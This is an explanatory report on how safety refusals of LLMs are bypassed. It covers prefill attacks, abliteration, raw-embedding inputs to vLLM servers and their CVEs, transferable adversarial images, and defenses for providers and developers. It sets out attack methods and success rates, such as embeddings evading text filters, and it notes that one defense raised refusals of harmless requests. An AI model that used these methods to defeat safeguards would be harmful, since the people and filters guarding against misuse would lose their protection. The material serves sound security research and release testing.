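Someone who has a model's weights can often get past its refusals without optimizing anything, by writing the first words of the response and letting the model continue. This is called prefilling. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 23 kinds of opening, with five variants each, on 50 open-weight models. It used 179 clearly harmful requests and counted a success only if two judge models both found the response seriously harmful.

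All 50 models were vulnerable. Among six large recent models, the best kind of prefilled opening succeeded on about 32% of requests to Qwen3-Next Thinking, 74% to GLM-4.7 and over 90% to the other four. An attacker who could try all 115 openings succeeded on 75% of requests to Qwen3-Next Thinking and on nearly all requests to most other models. Part of this success comes from the number of tries, since DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful response to 83% of requests when the researchers asked 115 times with no prefill.

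Prefilling can also make a model less capable. Openings placed in GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning succeeded only 25% of the time. Openings that skipped the reasoning worked on at least 99% of requests, but they lowered the model's accuracy on a math test by 10 to 54 percentage points. An opening tailored to the model succeeded 92.2% of the time and lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points.

Schwinn and colleagues supplied a compliant opening along with the learned vectors in their embedding attack, and that opening could have contributed substantially to the attack's success. In these results, a generic opening alone succeeded on 19.6% of requests across the six large models, and one that referred to the request succeeded on 47.1%. These models are much newer than Llama 2, so the rates don't carry over directly.

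The other shortcut is abliteration, which edits the weights to erase a refusal direction. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests both shortcuts on models trained to withstand harmful fine-tuning. One defense, TAR (tamper attack resistance), trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Another, SEAM, is designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. The table shows how often attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on AdvBench.

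| Version | No attack | Generic opening | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard refusal training | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| With SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| With TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |

The last column overstates the attack's success because it counts the best of 96 edits for each request. But a single edit, chosen in advance using other requests, still succeeded 84% of the time against SEAM. TAR was more resistant here, though its resistance seems to depend on the setup. On another benchmark, BeaverTails, abliteration succeeded against TAR 26% of the time in one experiment and 83% in another. Prefilling had little effect, probably because Kuo and colleagues used one fixed, generic opening, a kind that was among the least effective in tests by Struppek and colleagues.

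Kuo and colleagues also trained models to keep refusing after abliteration. In a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, this training lowered abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

Embedding attacks mainly make it more convenient to stop an open-weight model from refusing, rather than giving attackers a new kind of access. They can take less computation than fine-tuning if the attacker has only a few requests, and they leave the weights unchanged, so a check of the model file wouldn't detect them. But prefilling has the same advantages and doesn't require searching for a vector. Learned vectors are more useful for behavior that prefilling a few words of the response can't produce, such as imitating a model trained to be better at math.

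### Servers that accept raw embeddings

Embedding attacks matter more when the attacker can send vectors to a model that someone else runs. A text-only interface prevents this because the server looks up the embeddings itself. But some serving software can accept embeddings directly, including vLLM, a widely used open-source program.

vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* explains how this works. The client sends a table of numbers with one row per position and one column per embedding dimension. The server skips the tokenizer and the embedding lookup and passes the rows to the model's first layer. That is where a soft prompt enters, so a client can use any soft prompt, but not a prefix that sets vectors at every layer.

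A client can send embeddings to vLLM in two ways. With the Completions interface, vLLM adds no chat formatting, so the client has to supply the whole conversation, including any system prompt, and can leave out any written safety instructions the operator relies on. With the chat interface, the server adds the formatting, and the client can place embeddings anywhere in any message, including the system message. Earlier vLLM documentation lists only the Completions interface, so chat support seems to be newer. Both interfaces require the operator to turn on an option that the documentation reserves for trusted users, because embeddings of the wrong shape may crash the server.

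NVIDIA and AWS build on this feature. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes it for NIM, the company's packaged model server, where it works only with vLLM. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* covers Amazon's own AI chips and suggests using the feature when another system, such as an image encoder, has already produced the embeddings. Operators install all of this software themselves, so a stranger can send embeddings only if an operator has turned the option on and given them access.

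NVIDIA calls embeddings a "secure alternative input method" for Dynamo, another of its serving systems, because users can convert sensitive text before it reaches the server. The privacy benefit is small if the client uses the model's ordinary embeddings, since anyone with the embedding table can match each embedding to its token.

If the server runs a public model, an attacker could get the same harmful text by running their own copy. Using the server gives them its computing power, and possibly access to the tools and private data that the operator has connected to the model. Embeddings can also get past a filter that reads the user's text. The operator could convert each vector to its nearest token and check the resulting text, but small changes to embeddings can alter a response while still decoding to the original words.

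### Software faults in the embedding interface

The known security flaws in vLLM's embedding input are ordinary software faults. *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes the first, published in November 2025. It involves sparse tensors, which save space by listing only the nonzero numbers and their positions. PyTorch, which vLLM uses to load the tensors, didn't check these positions by default. A client could therefore declare a table of 20 rows and list a number for row 1,000,000. When vLLM expanded the list into a full table, it wrote that number into memory outside the table. This could crash the server and might let an attacker run their own code on it. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* rates the flaw "important", partly because an attacker could reach it over the network without logging in.

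NVD lists the flaw as fixed in version 0.11.1. But according to OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), an advisory in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, that version only turned embedding inputs off by default. Until version 0.13.0, which checks the positions, an attacker could still crash a server with these inputs turned back on. NVD listed the remaining weakness separately in June 2026 as *CVE-2026-56340* (2026).

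Two more faults followed that summer. OSV's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) reports that a request containing only embeddings could shut down the server if the model used a particular method of encoding positions. The developers fixed this in version 0.24.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) describes a way around the position check. The check depended on a setting shared by the whole program, so embeddings processed at the same time could interfere with it. The developers fixed this in version 0.26.0.

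These faults are unrelated to safety training. A malformed table can crash the server whether or not the model would refuse the request, and fixing the faults doesn't prevent a jailbreak made of valid vectors. Size limits don't prevent one either, because an embedding attack may need only one vector. vLLM's *Security* gives a default limit of 2 gibibytes for an expanded embedding input, which is enough for 262,144 vectors at 16 bits per number and 4,096 dimensions.

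The same page warns that vLLM's API key doesn't protect every endpoint on the server. A client without the key can run the model through one unprotected endpoint and update its weights through another, which is probably far more access than the operator intended. The page recommends using a gateway that exposes only approved endpoints and letting only trusted administrators load LoRA adapters.

### Vectors from a different model

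An attacker who doesn't know a server's weights might try vectors trained on another model. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show why this usually fails. Consider a network that computes

f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is its internal vector for the input x, and w is a fixed vector. A second network has the internal vector Q⁻¹φ(x) and the fixed vector Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every x, and any change to x affects them equally.

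Adding the same vector δ to their internal vectors, however, changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ. For example, if w and δ are both (1, 0) and Q is a quarter turn, the first output rises by 1 and the second doesn't change. If Q is a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the best attack on the first network has, on average, an effect about 1.2% as large on the second, and is equally likely to raise or lower the second's output.

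Gupta and colleagues tested whether soft prompts transfer between models, using eight language models grouped by embedding width. They trained a universal soft prompt of 80 vectors on one model and used it on the others in its group, repeating the attack five times for each model. The vectors rarely made the other models more harmful, even when they worked well on the original. Text suffixes avoid this particular problem because each model looks up its own embeddings for them, but they also transfer unevenly.

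Vectors trained on one model can work on another if the two models' internal vectors are closely aligned. A company that lightly fine-tunes a public model and keeps the new weights secret may therefore get little protection, since vectors trained on the public version might still work on the company's version.

### Images and audio

Many chat models accept images. Typically, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a small connector network converts them to the width of the text embeddings. The language model then processes them together with the text. Pixel values can change in small steps, so an attacker can optimize an image by following gradients, much as they would optimize a soft prompt. The attacker has only partial control, because the vectors must be ones that the encoder produces from some picture.

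Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They optimized images to make a model answer harmful requests in general. This always worked on the attacked model in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not its language model had received safety training. An image optimized on eight models at once worked on all eight, but not on any model outside that group.

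The images transferred only between nearly identical models. An image optimized on one model raised the harmfulness score of three others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. The three models had started from the same weights and trained on the same data plus some extra data. When the researchers attacked one model and then kept training it, the image gradually lost its effect. Attacking eight models closely related to a target produced an image that worked almost as well on the target itself.

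Gupta and colleagues argue that images fail to transfer between models for the same reason soft prompts do, because the language model receives both as vectors. In their tests, images transferred when two models' connectors produced closely aligned vectors. Text suffixes optimized on two image-reading models succeeded on up to 100% of requests for some other models and on none for others.

Some evidence from that time was positive. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) describes images that work as soft prompts and transfer between models with different architectures. But the images were designed to change the tone or political slant of an answer, which may be easier than overcoming a refusal.

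Results from 2026 suggest that transfer has become easier. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) searched for one set of pixel changes that would steer a closed model's reading of any image toward a chosen target. On new images, their success rate beat that of the best earlier universal method by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0. *Mosaic* (2026) attacks closed models with images optimized on several open ones, but it also rewords the request, so its results can't be credited to the images alone.

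In the most recent study, *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) optimized images on an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and used them to jailbreak two commercial models. The attack succeeded on 41.9% of harmful requests for GPT-5.6 and 47.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An older method that writes the harmful request into the picture succeeded on 17.3% and 19.7%.

This attack needs the target model's responses to earlier jailbreak images, which the researchers use to train two small classifiers for each target. One predicts whether the model will answer, and the other predicts whether the answer will be harmful. The classifiers guide the search on the open model. Removing the first classifier lowered the success rate on another open model, InternVL3.5-8B, from 70.0% to 39.3%, and removing the second lowered it to 54.9%.

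But transfer doesn't always require such classifiers. FORCE, a competing method that tries to avoid relying on features specific to one model, reached 66.1% on InternVL. Zhang and colleagues also made a universal image that worked on 34 of 40 new requests for Qwen3-VL and 22 of 40 for InternVL. These results are quite different from the 2024 failures, although the models, requests and judges have also changed.

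Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the same requests succeeded on the commercial models with an ordinary image or no image, so we can't tell how much the optimized pixels added. On the open models, plain text requests succeeded only 5% to 6% of the time.

There is much less evidence on audio. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack by Geng and colleagues (2025) that optimizes images or recordings so that their embeddings match those of a harmful instruction. Because the attack needs no harmful text, a filter that checks only the user's text would miss it.

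### What a provider can check

A filter on the model's responses is the most general protection because it applies whether the attack arrived as text, pixels or vectors. Struppek and colleagues point out that providers of closed models can use such filters, while anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch them off. If users can see the model's reasoning, the filter has to check that too. In the prefill tests, several models gave detailed harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer.

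Checks on the input are less reliable. A limit on the size of each embedding would catch unusually large learned vectors, such as the five that defend against prompt injection, but would miss attacks like those by Easley and Farquhar, which barely changed the embeddings. Altering images before the model processes them doesn't seem to be enough either, since Zhang and colleagues report that their attack still worked after resizing, compression, cropping and blurring.

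Providers could also offer text to everyone but limit raw embeddings and fine-tuning to customers whose identity they have checked. They should restrict prefilling too, because several providers' APIs support it and it needs no special skill. Providers that host fine-tuning can test each new model on harmful requests before deploying it. Limits on repeated queries would slow attacks like the one by Zhang and colleagues, because the attacker has to collect many responses from the target to train the classifiers.

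### What to test before releasing weights

A developer who plans to publish a model's weights should test the model against the attacks users will be able to run. Che and colleagues note that Meta's safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 reportedly didn't include attacks that modify the model. They compare testing with these attacks to the engineering practice of checking a structure under heavier loads than it should ever have to bear.

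Attacks on a model's internals can also help predict how well text attacks will work. In the unlearning experiments by Che and colleagues, three factors explained 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked on the 65 models. Models that were vulnerable to embedding attacks also tended to be vulnerable to text attacks. The researchers used results from four of the attacks to predict each model's worst result under text attacks. The correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when those four included some attacks that modify the model.

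That evidence is narrower than the number of models suggests, because nearly all of them are snapshots from eight training runs. The correlations were also weaker for a separate text attack from the UK AI Security Institute. When Che and colleagues repeated the analysis for refusals, they had only nine models and found no reliable correlation between the two kinds of attack.

It makes sense to try the simplest attacks first. If tailored prefills or abliteration remove a model's refusals, the developer should assess its risks as if it never refused, and an embedding attack will hardly change the release decision. An embedding attack is more informative when the simpler attacks fail, as long as it gets as much tuning and as many tries as the fine-tuning attacks. The developer should also check whether the answers the attacks produce are accurate and useful, because an incorrect answer may do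 little harm.

Tests of a model that will stay behind an API should cover the whole service, including its filters and every kind of input it accepts. Text attacks should count most because they are closest to what most users can do. Embedding attacks should serve as a worst-case check.

If the main concern is dangerous knowledge, refusal training is a weak basis for releasing weights. Leaving the material out of the training data gives better protection, although users can still supply it in the prompt. After discovering a problem, a provider can add a filter to its API or withdraw the model from it, but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A developer who is unsure can offer the model through an API first and decide later whether to release the weights.
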